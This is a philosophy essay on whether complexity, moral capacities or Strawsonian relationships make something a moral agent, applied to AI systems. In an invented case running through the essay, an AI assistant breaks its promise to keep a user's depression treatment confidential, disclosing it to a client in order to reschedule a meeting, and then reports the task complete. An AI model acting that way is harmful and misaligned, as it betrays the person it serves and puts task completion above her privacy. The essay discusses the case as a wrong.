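# Complexity, relationships and moral agency: Strawson's account of responsibility and artificial agents

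## What the question asks

A moral agent is something that can act rightly or wrongly and is answerable for what it does. Ordinary adults are moral agents, while storms and thermostats are not. Philosophers disagree about corporations and machines, and much of the disagreement is about what makes something a moral agent. One answer is complexity. On this view, a system with enough parts, connected in the right way, would be a moral agent whatever it was made of. Another answer is relationships. People make demands on one another, resent it when others ignore those demands and feel grateful when others do more than they had to, and perhaps a moral agent is something that can take part in these exchanges. The relational idea owes most to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson and his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Complexity and relationships might also make something a moral agent only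 in combination.

### Agents, patients and responsibility

Writers use the term "moral agent" in several senses, and something can be a moral agent in one sense but not another. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, lists some of them: something that we expect to meet moral standards, has moral obligations, is open to praise and blame, is competent in moral matters, or governs itself. For example, a tactless teenager may be obligated to be kind but have very little competence at it. Semler's working definition is "a genuine source of moral action", meaning roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. Theories of moral agency differ over what that takes.

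An agent is morally responsible, in this sense, if others may properly praise or blame it for what it does. The word "responsible" also has uses that involve no praise or blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* (2001) gives two. Heavy spring rain is responsible for the thick vegetation that follows, meaning that the rain causes it, and it is a judge's responsibility to instruct the jury, meaning that the judge has a duty to do so.

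Being a moral agent is also different from being responsible for a given act. Suppose that someone flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. *Moral Responsibility*, a later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry under the same title, uses this example to show that her ignorance may clear her of blame even though she caused the explosion. She is still a moral agent. A small child who flips the same switch, by contrast, is not yet someone we can properly blame for such things at all.

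A moral patient is something that others can wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being with moral status matters for its own sake, so unjustified cruelty to an animal with that status wrongs the animal, regardless of how it affects anyone else. This does not require the animal to have duties of its own.

Infants are the clearest case of a patient that is not an agent, since parents who neglect an infant wrong it, but the infant does nothing wrong by screaming all night. Toddlers do things on purpose, so Semler counts them as agents, but not as moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

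Corporations are the usual candidates for agency without patiency. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's internal decision structure can give it something that works like beliefs and desires, so that the company itself acts. Philip Pettit later argued, according to *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, that corporations have autonomy, normative judgement and self-control, and so qualify as morally responsible agents. *Zombies Incorporated*, a paper on corporate agency, reports that many philosophers accept some such view, but few regard corporations as moral patients on a par with human beings. This combination has intuitive appeal. For example, someone can blame a chemical company for poisoning a river and also think that dissolving the company would wrong no one, as long as its staff and creditors lost nothing.

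Not everybody accepts that something can be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Kenneth Silver has argued that corporations are both, while *Zombies Incorporated* defends the view that they merely mimic agency, because they have no experiences. In *Moral agents*, Haksar (1998) doubted that anything could be a moral agent without also being owed consideration for its own sake, unless "moral agency" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. Kantians hold that all and only persons are moral agents, and that the same is true of moral patients. Each of these positions needs an argument, because the definitions alone do not imply that whatever can do wrong can also be wronged. Calling a machine a moral agent therefore does not by itself imply that anyone could wrong it.

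### Need, sufficiency and grounding

Suppose someone says that moral agency is a matter of some feature F, which might be complexity, or moral understanding, or a place in a community. The remark could mean any of the following:

- Moral agents need F: nothing could be a moral agent without it.
- F is sufficient for moral agency: anything that had F would have to be a moral agent.
- F grounds moral agency: a thing is a moral agent in virtue of having F, and having F is what its moral agency consists in.

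The most modest kind of claim is that something is necessary for moral agency. If Semler is right that moral agents need moral concepts, then toddlers are not moral agents, but having those concepts may not be enough.

Sufficiency looks much closer to grounding, and people often confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) illustrates the difference with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. In the right circumstances (they work for the firm and have a dispute with it), their picketing suffices for a strike. But it also suffices for two and two making four, in the sense that there is no possible situation in which they picket and two and two don't make four. Nobody thinks the picketing is the reason two and two make four. A feature that suffices for something is always accompanied by it, but may not explain it.

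The arithmetic example may seem like a trick, since anything at all is sufficient for a truth of arithmetic. *The Unity of Grounding* (Berker 2015) uses an older example that does not have this weakness. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro proposes that an act is pious if and only if all the gods love it. If this is true and could not have been otherwise, the gods' love is both necessary and sufficient for piety. Socrates can still ask whether the act is pious because the gods love it or whether they love it because it is pious, since "if and only if" holds in both directions and "because" holds in only one. If the gods love the act because it is pious, they reliably detect its piety but do not make it pious.

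The question about moral agents has the same structure. Suppose people could sustain relationships of mutual demand with all moral agents and with nothing else. This would not show whether these beings are moral agents because others can hold them to demands, or the reverse. Complexity raises a similar problem. If every system above some level of complexity understood moral reasons, and such understanding were sufficient for moral agency, then that level of complexity would be sufficient too. But the understanding might still be what made each system a moral agent, with the complexity only producing that understanding.

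Grounds also differ from causes. In the strike example, earlier events, such as the employer's handling of pay and benefits, caused the strike, but the strike itself consisted in the picketing. Children plausibly become moral agents partly because adults scold them, thank them and ask them to explain themselves. Taken as a claim about upbringing, this makes relationships a cause of moral agency, as the pay dispute was a cause of the strike. A philosopher who holds that relationships ground moral agency makes the stronger claim that moral agency consists in relationships, as the strike consisted in the picketing.

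A full ground explains the whole of what it grounds, while a partial ground contributes to the explanation, often alongside others. The suggestion that complexity and relationships are together enough for moral agency is interesting only if each is a partial ground. Showing that everything with both features is a moral agent would not establish this, because that would also be true if relationships alone were enough and complexity contributed nothing.

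### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" can also mislead in discussions of machines, because engineers and moral philosophers use it differently. It comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and according to White's *Autonomous Reboot*, it first applied to cities and states that made their own laws. Immanuel Kant's ethics applies the idea to individuals. A person is autonomous in this sense when she governs herself by her own reasons rather than simply following an inclination or somebody else's rule.

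In engineering, a system is autonomous when it runs without human control. White cites Michael Arbib's description of such a machine as one that has considerable control over its sensory inputs and selects actions by adaptive criteria instead of a rigid program. This kind of autonomy can be a great technical achievement without having any bearing on self-government. Ryan Tonkens, whose challenge to machine ethics is White's starting point, gives the example of a military robot that could not withhold fire after receiving a sound order to shoot. The robot might find and track its target without human control, but it would not decide whether to shoot. Conversely, a clerk whose supervisor checks every step has almost no autonomy in the engineer's sense, but she can refuse to falsify a record because she thinks it wrong.

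Calling a self-driving car autonomous does not show that it meets a condition of moral agency, because the word means something different when applied to moral agents. This does not rule out machines that govern themselves by reasons of their own, and White argues that suitably built ones could.

The phrase "ethical agent" also has several senses, which the philosopher James Moor has classified. The broadest is the ethical-impact agent, which *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* describes as anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as when a cash machine pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in varied situations, work out what should be done and settle conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent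 makes such judgements too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something); normal adult human beings are Moor's main example. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that one agent may belong to several of these kinds and that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. Only full ethical agents are clearly moral agents in the sense of being answerable. When a robot short of that level goes wrong, Moor proposes holding it causally responsible and repairing it.

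### Four answers

On one view, a system is a moral agent if it is complex enough, where complexity depends on the number, variety and organisation of its parts. This view is appealing because human beings are very complex and thermostats are not, and because it applies equally to biological and artificial systems.

Capacity views hold that moral agency consists in having certain abilities, regardless of one's relationships with others. Semler discusses four such abilities: acting intentionally, possessing moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. On these views, someone shipwrecked alone for thirty years would remain a moral agent, because she would still have these abilities even with nobody to blame or thank her.

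Most writers before Strawson assumed that we first judge whether a person meets some independent standard of responsibility, and that praise and blame rest on this judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson argued instead that we understand what it is to be responsible through the part that resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes play in our relationships. He thought that these attitudes do not suit everyone, including very young children. Readers disagree about whether such exceptions show that responsibility depends on a person's capacities after all.

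The practice-first view goes further and holds that participating in practices of moral responsibility is what makes a being a moral agent. Behdadi uses an approach of this kind in *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*. On this view, being a moral agent would be somewhat like being a player in a game, since playing is all it takes to be a player.

Much of this can be true at once. Someone who thinks moral agency rests on capacities can agree that those capacities need a complex brain or something equally intricate, and that children acquire them only among other people. The sharp disagreement is over grounding, that is, whether something is a moral agent in virtue of its complexity, its capacities or its relationships.

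### A broken confidence

In 2026, "AI agent" usually means a program built around a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text and follow instructions. A user describes a task in ordinary language. The model's output can include commands to search a mailbox, edit a file or send a message, and the surrounding program executes each command and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the output marks the task as finished, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. The program may take many steps without anyone approving each one, so it can be autonomous in the engineer's sense.

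In an invented case, Nadia uses an AI assistant of this kind at work. She tells it that she is about to start treatment for depression and asks it not to tell anyone else. It replies with a promise to do so. Later she asks it to move a client presentation from Thursday to the following week. The client, Owen, writes back that he will change the date only for a serious reason. The assistant replies that Nadia begins treatment for depression on Thursday. Owen agrees, and the assistant reports that the task is complete. Nadia reads the exchange and writes to the assistant that she had trusted it. It replies that it is sorry, that it should not have told Owen, that her privacy mattered more than the date, and that it will not do this again.

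Nothing malfunctioned. Nadia's request for confidentiality was still in the text the model was working from, and the assistant could have told Owen that the reason was private or gone back to Nadia for instructions. Words such as "promise" and "sorry" describe the messages the software produced and leave open whether it promised or apologized in the full sense.

Nadia is a moral patient, and somebody may well have wronged her, perhaps the company that sold the assistant or the employer that told her to use it. Whether the assistant also wronged her is disputed, though the question would hardly arise if a human secretary had written the same emails. On the complexity view, the answer depends on how the system is organised. A capacity theorist would ask whether the promise of confidence could count as a moral reason for the assistant, or only as more text. Someone who follows Strawson would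 ask whether the disclosure showed disregard for Nadia and whether her resentment has a fitting target. On a practice-first view, the messages that followed matter as much as the disclosure, because participants in moral practice answer complaints.

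## The view that enough complexity makes a moral agent

### The argument from parts

The best argument for the complexity view starts from human beings. An adult is a moral agent made of cells, none of which can keep or break a promise. Unless people have souls, she consists only of these cells and the way they are organised. Organisation must therefore be enough to make a moral agent out of parts that are not moral agents.

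Human development supports the view that enough complexity makes a moral agent. A fertilised egg is not a moral agent. As it develops, its cells multiply, specialise and form connections, and biologists have found no later moment at which a new kind of ingredient enters. It is also not obvious why the material should matter. Imagine that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with electronic devices that respond to every signal exactly as the old cells did. She still keeps most of her promises and apologises when she breaks one. Anyone who denies that she is still a moral agent has to explain what she lost. Consciousness is one candidate, though losing it would make no difference that her friends could notice.

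However, the argument shows only that there is some way of organising parts that makes anything organised that way a moral agent. The complexity view needs the stronger claim that anything that reaches a certain level of complexity is a moral agent, however its parts are organised. George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* consists of letters, spaces and punctuation marks, none of which tells a story by itself. Some arrangement of these marks is therefore enough to tell a story, but a few hundred thousand words of gibberish could be as long and varied as *Middlemarch* without telling one.

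The blogger jackmastermind, in *Complexity is a cop-out*, draws a similar distinction for moral patients. Someone who calls a thermostat too simple to be a moral patient may mean that patients need some further property that only complex things have. In that case the thermostat doesn't matter because it lacks that property, which the speaker still has to name. Or the speaker may mean that complexity itself makes something a patient, though the blogger doubts that anyone seriously believes this. A Rube Goldberg machine, which performs a trivial task through a needlessly long chain of steps, does not matter more because it has more steps. Extra steps also don't bring a machine any closer to being a blameworthy agent.

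The claim that nothing is added to the parts may be true of what is inside a person, but some things are what they are partly because of their history or surroundings. A perfect forgery of a ten-pound note has the same materials in the same arrangement as a real one, but it is not money, because the Bank of England did not issue it. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that robots may be in a similar position. Drawing on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history, they argue that even if a robot had every capacity that moral agency usually requires, its origin in engineering would undermine its autonomy and therefore its responsibility. But children do not choose their genes or upbringing either, so this argument needs to explain why engineering undermines autonomy when ordinary parenting does not.

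Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go further and deny that agency is a property of an individual that anyone could locate or quantify. They hold that it emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer. If they or Hakli and Mäkelä are right, organisation might be enough for moral agency only in a being with the right history or social interactions.

### Moral agents without minds

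In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) base moral agency only on how a system behaves and changes. In their account, a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this approach "mind-less morality".

The account starts with what an observer can detect. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values and a statement of the feature it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. For example, when three people discuss the same car, its owner may mention the anti-theft device and the garage, a mechanic the new paint and the worn leather, and an insurer the running costs and the market value. They are describing the car at different levels of abstraction, and all their descriptions can be accurate.

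At a given level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent if it has these features:

- Interactivity: the thing and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without that change being a direct response to something outside it.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

One of their examples is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Menace has a box for each of about 300 positions, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the available moves. An operator picks a bead at random and plays the move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it made. The operator doubles those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win. After enough games, Menace never loses.

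Whether Menace is an agent depends on the level of abstraction. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond and make its own moves, but has no evidence that it learns. Over a whole tournament its play improves, so it appears to change its own rules and counts as an agent. Someone who can also see the boxes and the instructions finds one fixed rule for adding and removing beads. At this level only the contents of the boxes change, so Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent. Floridi and Sanders think the tournament view suits most modern software, because its users cannot read the code.

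Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. In their example, a security camera records H and W in a hospital. Each monitors a patient, adjusts the room and revises its procedures based on past successes and failures. H kills its patient, while W cures its patient. One is a human and the other is a machine, but the recording does not show which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

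They assess such agents with a threshold. A formula turns the values of the observables into a single value, and people decide how high that value may go. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action exceeds it, and it need not know that the threshold exists. For a hospital thermostat that responds to patients' condition, the value might be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, it might be the percentage of messages the filter misplaces.

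Critics may object that artificial agents have no goals, intentions or freedom, and that nobody can hold them responsible. Floridi and Sanders reply that programmers can easily add goal-directed behaviour. They argue that intentions are not observable, and that an agent can be a source of good or evil without them. They also argue that a machine is free in the sense that matters, because it could have acted differently had it chosen differently.

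They take the objection about responsibility more seriously, and concede that praising or blaming an artificial agent would be ridiculous. They answer it by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for some good or evil if it is the source of it. It is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, in which case it may deserve praise or blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried climber is accountable for something good but not responsible for it, because for the dog the search is a game. Oedipus was likewise accountable but not responsible for killing his father, which he had tried to avoid. People can deal with an accountable machine by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it without a backup.

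This account fits the AI assistant that told Owen about Nadia's treatment for depression. At the level of the emails, the assistant reacts to messages, takes steps that no one individually requests and changes its later replies based on earlier ones. It was a source of harm, so its makers should modify it. But when Nadia complains to the assistant, she treats it as something that should answer for what it did, and an accountable agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense need not be able to answer for anything. Their "responsible agent" is closer to a moral agent in the ordinary sense, and they do not claim that artificial agents are responsible.

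Their account also gives little support to the idea that the amount of complexity matters. Menace, which consists of about 300 matchboxes, counts as an agent, and it would count as a moral agent if its task were morally important. A hurricane is far more complex, but it fails the test of adaptability because it does not revise the rules by which it changes.

A further difficulty with relying on levels of abstraction is that a company could apparently end its software's agency by publishing the code, although the software would behave exactly as before. Floridi and Sanders hold that some levels are more informative or better suited to a purpose than others. They can also point out that human learning might look like a fixed process to someone who could see every neuron. This treats people and machines alike, but it does not settle which level to use when deciding whether somebody deserves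 blame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show how human moral agents differ from computers. It also raises the question of whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for its behaviour.

### Apparent intentions and higher-order thoughts

*When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins 2006) builds on this approach but sets a higher standard. The robot must be autonomous in the engineer's sense, so a remotely piloted drone does not qualify. Its behaviour must be complex enough that observers can explain it only by attributing to the robot an intention to do good or harm. They must also be able to make sense of what it does only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. A robot nurse might meet all these conditions if its programming enabled it to understand its role in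 caring for a patient. Sullins does not require the robot's intentions and beliefs to be real in any strict sense, as long as they appear in its conduct and guide it. He thought that no such nurse yet existed, but that highly complex interactive robots would eventually be moral agents.

One objection is that robots only do what their programs determine. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord illustrated it with PERI, a laboratory robot that either holds on to a globe, which represents a good act, or drops it, which represents a bad one. PERI's program determines which it does. Adding a random element would make the robot less predictable but would not make its choice free. Sullins replies that upbringing and culture program human beings too, so the objection would also show that no human being is a moral agent. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing programmed from outside can be a moral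 agent, but it does not show that PERI has whatever people acquire from their upbringing.

Complexity matters to Sullins because it forces observers to talk about intentions. But whether observers have to talk this way depends partly on what they know. A child may only be able to explain a mechanical toy by saying that it wants to reach the wall, while the toymaker can explain it with a spring and a wheel. Present language models easily meet Sullins's condition, since even their developers usually cannot explain a particular reply by tracing the arithmetic behind it. This difficulty might be evidence of something like intention, or it might only show that the arithmetic is hard to follow.

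The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more specific about what a machine would need. *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (Dennett 1997), later published online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, discusses the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs, desires and the rationality to act on them. The chess computer Deep Blue was one. When it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, it deserved the credit for the winning moves, because its designers had not found them. But it could not have deserved blame for anything, since it could not even cheat.

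Dennett holds that moral responsibility requires a higher-order intentional system, which has beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue does not search the same line of play twice, but this is a fixed feature of its design, and it cannot notice and criticise a weakness in how it plays. HAL, by contrast, remarks that it cannot rid itself of a suspicion about the mission, so it seems to keep track of its own thoughts. The same ability makes insincerity possible, because a declaration of loyalty can be insincere only if the speaker is capable of meaning it. Dennett adds that a moral agent needs some understanding of human life, but not much, since many responsible people are bad at imagining themselves in someone else's position.

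Dennett thought that the extra software would dwarf the original Deep Blue project, so a machine of this kind would certainly be more complex. But the additions matter because of what they do, since giving Deep Blue a thousand times as many chess processors would make it much more complex but no more able to examine its own motives. Dennett also presents higher-order intentionality as necessary for moral responsibility, which leaves open whether anything else is needed.

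He disagrees with Hakli and Mäkelä about history. He argues that programmers could, in principle, create a being with an invented past and exactly the capabilities and dispositions of a real person. That being would have the same moral standing as the person.

### Measuring complexity

If complexity itself made something a moral agent, moral agents should score higher than everything else on some measure of complexity. Mathematicians and engineers have devised several precise measures, but moral agents do not score highest on any of them.

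The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and stops. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A long series of coin tosses almost always has close to the highest complexity possible for its length, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k digits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k digits shorter than itself. If k is 10, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself, however long the strings are.

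Random noise therefore scores higher on this measure than almost anything with a useful structure. If someone rewired a person's brain at random, keeping the same number of neurons and connections, she would die, but her brain would probably count as more complex, because the wiring would have fewer patterns that could shorten a full description of it.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure in the 1980s that avoids this result. The logical depth of a string is, roughly, the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest program or one nearly as short. Repetitive strings are shallow, and so are records of coin tosses, because their shortest program simply contains the tosses and prints them. A deep string has a short description but takes a lot of computation to produce from that description. Living things are plausibly deep in a similar sense because of their long evolutionary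 history, so logical depth separates them from random noise much better than Kolmogorov complexity does. But Bennett's own examples of depth include a table of the positions of the moon and planets, which takes a long calculation to produce but cannot do anything right or wrong.

The usual measure of an artificial neural network's size is its parameter count, the number of adjustable numerical values it contains. Before training, these values are typically random, and a language model produces gibberish. Training changes the values but usually not their number, so a model that can discuss a broken promise may have the same parameter count as it had when it could not form a sentence. Neuron counts are no more helpful for identifying moral agents. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but few people conclude that elephants are more morally responsible for what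 they do.

### Block's lookup table

Someone might reply that these examples lack the right behaviour, and that an enormously complex system that also behaved like a moral agent would be one. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that gives a reason to doubt this. Its programmers list every possible conversation, up to a certain length, in which the machine's replies are sensible. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next reply.

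With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the list would have to cover (10^4)^100, or 10^400, possible exchanges of 100 words. Most of these are nonsense, and the programmers could leave them out. But even if only ten words could sensibly follow at each point, there would still be 10^100 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Nobody could build the machine, but the example is meant to show what would follow if somebody did.

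If Nadia had been writing to this machine, it could have promised to keep her secret, disclosed it and then produced the same apology word for word. Anyone who saw only the messages would describe them in terms of intentions and duties, as Sullins requires. But the machine only finds the right line and prints it. The apology is there because a programmer judged it a sensible thing to say at that point. Block concluded that the intelligence in these conversations belongs to the programmers and that the machine has none. If he is right, a machine can have a huge number of parts and converse faultlessly without being a moral agent.

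How complex the table is depends on the measure. It has far more entries than a brain has cells, and it would not fit in the universe. If the programmers chose each entry separately and arbitrarily, its Kolmogorov complexity would also be enormous. But if a compact program generated all the entries, the table's Kolmogorov complexity would be little greater than the program's.

Functionalists can fairly reply that Block's machine may be complex, but it has the wrong kind of complexity. They hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its role, including what causes it and how it combines with other mental states to produce behaviour. In a human secretary, a single belief that Nadia wants privacy would influence how the secretary replied to Owen, what she wrote in the calendar and how she explained herself if asked. In Block's machine, each of these responses is a separate entry,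 and a programmer could change one without affecting the rest.

Computer scientists, including Scott Aaronson, have added that the table's size matters. A machine that converses well and fits inside a building cannot have a separate entry for every conversation, so it has to use patterns that many conversations share. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. That is tiny compared with Block's table, so current AI systems must do more than look up whole conversations.

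The functionalist reply preserves the idea that organisation can be enough, but its defenders must then specify which kind of complexity is the right kind. The natural answers refer to what the organisation enables a system to do, such as use one belief to guide many actions or criticise its own motives. These abilities would then make the system a moral agent, and its complexity would matter only as a means to them.

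Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, begins by asking whether a robot vacuum cleaner differs from a human agent only in complexity. His functionalist answer leaves room for artificial moral agents. He rejects any requirement that a moral agent have particular inner states, because we cannot verify such states in other people either. This is a reason to be cautious about what we require of machines. But it does not support counting Block's machine as a moral agent, because we know how that machine produces its replies, and knowing this makes it hard to believe that the machine means them.

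### The halting problem

A different objection is that no machine could have the right organisation, because computers face mathematical limits that human beings escape. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, bases an argument of this kind on the halting problem, which comes from Alan Turing's work in 1936. No program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted, so the predictor would be wrong about that program.

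Passamonti applies this to machines that learn their moral principles from data. He represents a moral question as determining whether an action has a certain moral property and is consistent with the machine's existing commitments. In his example, a military drone is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. After it decides to strike an airbase and sets its course, civilians gather near the target, so it has to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, the earlier decision stands, and the drone strikes without having decided to do so in the new circumstances.

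Engineers might want a separate "Moral Checking Machine" to determine in advance whether a drone would reach a decision. Passamonti argues that the halting problem makes such a checker impossible. He also holds that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances and in the time available. Since nobody can guarantee this for machines that learn their principles from data, he concludes that they are not moral agents. He leaves open how far the argument applies to machines that get their principles directly from programmers.

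Turing's result does not support such a strong conclusion. It rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but engineers can often prove that a particular program will finish. They could give the drone two seconds to decide and have it abort the strike if it runs out of time. Passamonti might say that aborting is a default and not a decision. But the engineers could instead require the drone to act on its best assessment so far when time runs out, as people under pressure often do.

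Passamonti also relies on the fact that people cannot work out how these machines will behave by inspecting what they have learned. This makes it very hard to predict which decision a machine will reach, but it need not affect whether the machine reaches one. A standard language model produces text in small pieces, and the amount of arithmetic for each piece depends on the model's design and the length of the text so far. The surrounding program can limit the number of pieces, so people can know that the model will stop without understanding what it has learned.

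It is also doubtful that human beings could meet Passamonti's standard. He asserts that a human operator in the drone's position would always decide on something, even if only to continue, but he gives no argument. People freeze, faint or change their minds until it is too late, so if moral agency required a guarantee of reaching a decision every time, nobody would be a moral agent. An operator who froze at the controls would still be one, though we might excuse her for what happened.

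Defending the contrast by arguing that human thought is not computation would mean making a much larger claim, which the halting problem by itself gives no reason to accept. If a computer could in principle reproduce what a brain does, any limits on the computer's reasoning also apply to the brain's.

### Growing capability as evidence

The measured performance of AI systems improved rapidly up to 2026 in mathematics, programming and long tasks done without step-by-step human help, which has undermined some confident claims about what machines could never do. Dennett, for example, thought that the only practical way to give a machine HAL's competence was to have it learn for years in a body, among people. Language models have since acquired fluent conversation and broad knowledge of human life largely from text. This removes one reason for thinking that suitable machines must be very far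 off, but it does not contradict Dennett's account of moral responsibility, since he never thought a body was necessary in principle.

The gains are weaker evidence for the complexity view. Newer models with fewer parameters have often outperformed larger, older ones, so capability can increase without an increase in complexity. A test score also provides little evidence of how a system arrived at its answers, which was the important point in the functionalist reply to Block. Moral agents do not have to pass such tests either. Most adults could not solve a research problem in mathematics, but they are still answerable for their promises.

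*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship* (2025) argues that current AI systems are highly sophisticated but lack genuine agency or autonomy, partly because they pursue objectives that others set and cannot reflect critically on themselves. It allows that future systems might achieve a limited form of moral agency. Floridi now describes AI as a separation of successful agency from intelligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his talks. On his view, a system's success at a task would not show that it was intelligent.

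A more capable assistant might have moved Nadia's meeting without mentioning her treatment. It would score higher on a test of how well assistants protect private information, but its score would be the same whether it kept the secret because she had asked it to or because training had made it less likely to mention people's health in emails to clients.

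## The view that moral agency needs particular capacities

Most capacity views require a moral agent to be able to act intentionally, recognise moral considerations and act on them. On these views, it matters why an assistant keeps a secret. If it doesn't mention Nadia's treatment because she asked it not to, it acts on a moral reason, but if it is merely unlikely to mention anyone's health, it does not.

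On these views, complexity matters only as a means to such abilities. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Some of these children grow up to hold jobs and keep promises, and nobody thinks they are only half as responsible as other adults. What a brain is made of matters no more than its size. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ who speaks English and mixes with human beings, and asks whether TJ's status as a moral agent would change if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. A capacity theorist would say that it would change only if gummy worms could not support the necessary abilities.

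Having a capacity also differs from using it. A doctor who is asleep weighs no reasons, but she is still a moral agent. The main dispute among capacity theorists is whether a being that never had any experiences could have the necessary capacities. Whether every right or wrong act involves conscious thought is a separate question.

### Why feeling might be necessary

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma sets out what he takes to be the common view. Agents are intentional beings that perform acts, so a dog is an agent, but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not something it does by acting. A moral agent must also choose its acts freely, which requires at least that it be the direct cause of its own behaviour. A man does not meet this condition if somebody has just injected him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. Finally, a moral agent must know right from wrong, which Himma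 divides into several abilities:

- understanding concepts such as "wrong", "obligatory" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it
- noticing the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head
- applying principles correctly to clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

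Current language models produce text that seems to display every capacity on this list. But Himma thinks all these capacities presuppose consciousness, which is not on the list. He argues that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. On his view, a machine without consciousness could not be a moral agent, however sophisticated its computations were.

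This argument gives little support for its step from what blame can achieve to who deserves it. Historians blame dead tyrants, who can no longer feel ashamed. Himma could reply that the tyrants were capable of shame when they acted, but the example still suggests that blame need not aim at producing a feeling. Semler makes a similar point about praise. If we praise someone to make her happy, praising a being without experiences is pointless, but that being may still have done something praiseworthy.

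Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that Himma also thinks moral deliberation requires consciousness. They illustrate his position with a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious and acts with a purpose, but most people would not blame it. So even if consciousness is necessary for moral agency, it is not sufficient.

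*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) argues in more detail that moral agency requires feeling. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being but without experiences. It complains about the weather and cries at sad films without feeling cold or sad. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. It could do real good and harm, for example by giving to charity or betraying a friend, but this does not make it a moral agent, since hurricanes do harm too. She thinks that algorithms resemble zombies in some of the tasks they perform, such as selecting job candidates, although they are far from duplicating a whole person.

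Her main argument is that beings that cannot feel cannot value anything, and that beings that value nothing cannot act for moral reasons. A robot might see a woman struggling with heavy shopping and offer to carry it. According to Véliz, the woman's difficulty would be an instruction for the robot and not a reason, because nothing matters to the robot and it has no idea how aching arms feel. At most, an algorithm's "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. When people consider hurting someone, they can remember what pain is like, and the memory may make them flinch. Feeling therefore helps them understand what they would be doing and gives them a motive not to do it.

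Véliz thinks a moral agent needs some sense of what pain and pleasure are like, but need not have felt every kind of pain. Somebody who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. She does not think this sense is enough, because psychopaths can feel pain but lack guilt and sympathy, and she doubts that they are full moral agents. She also concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are really one category, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without the consciousness of a full ethical agent.

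Some of Véliz's supporting claims fit the software of 2021 better than the assistants of 2026. She wrote that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it one way or another. Today a language model will often change its plan when a user objects in ordinary English. It may also refuse a request and give moral reasons. Véliz could reply that the objection is just one more instruction and that the refusal is a product of training. But her case then rests entirely on the absence of feeling, because the difference is no longer visible in how the software responds.

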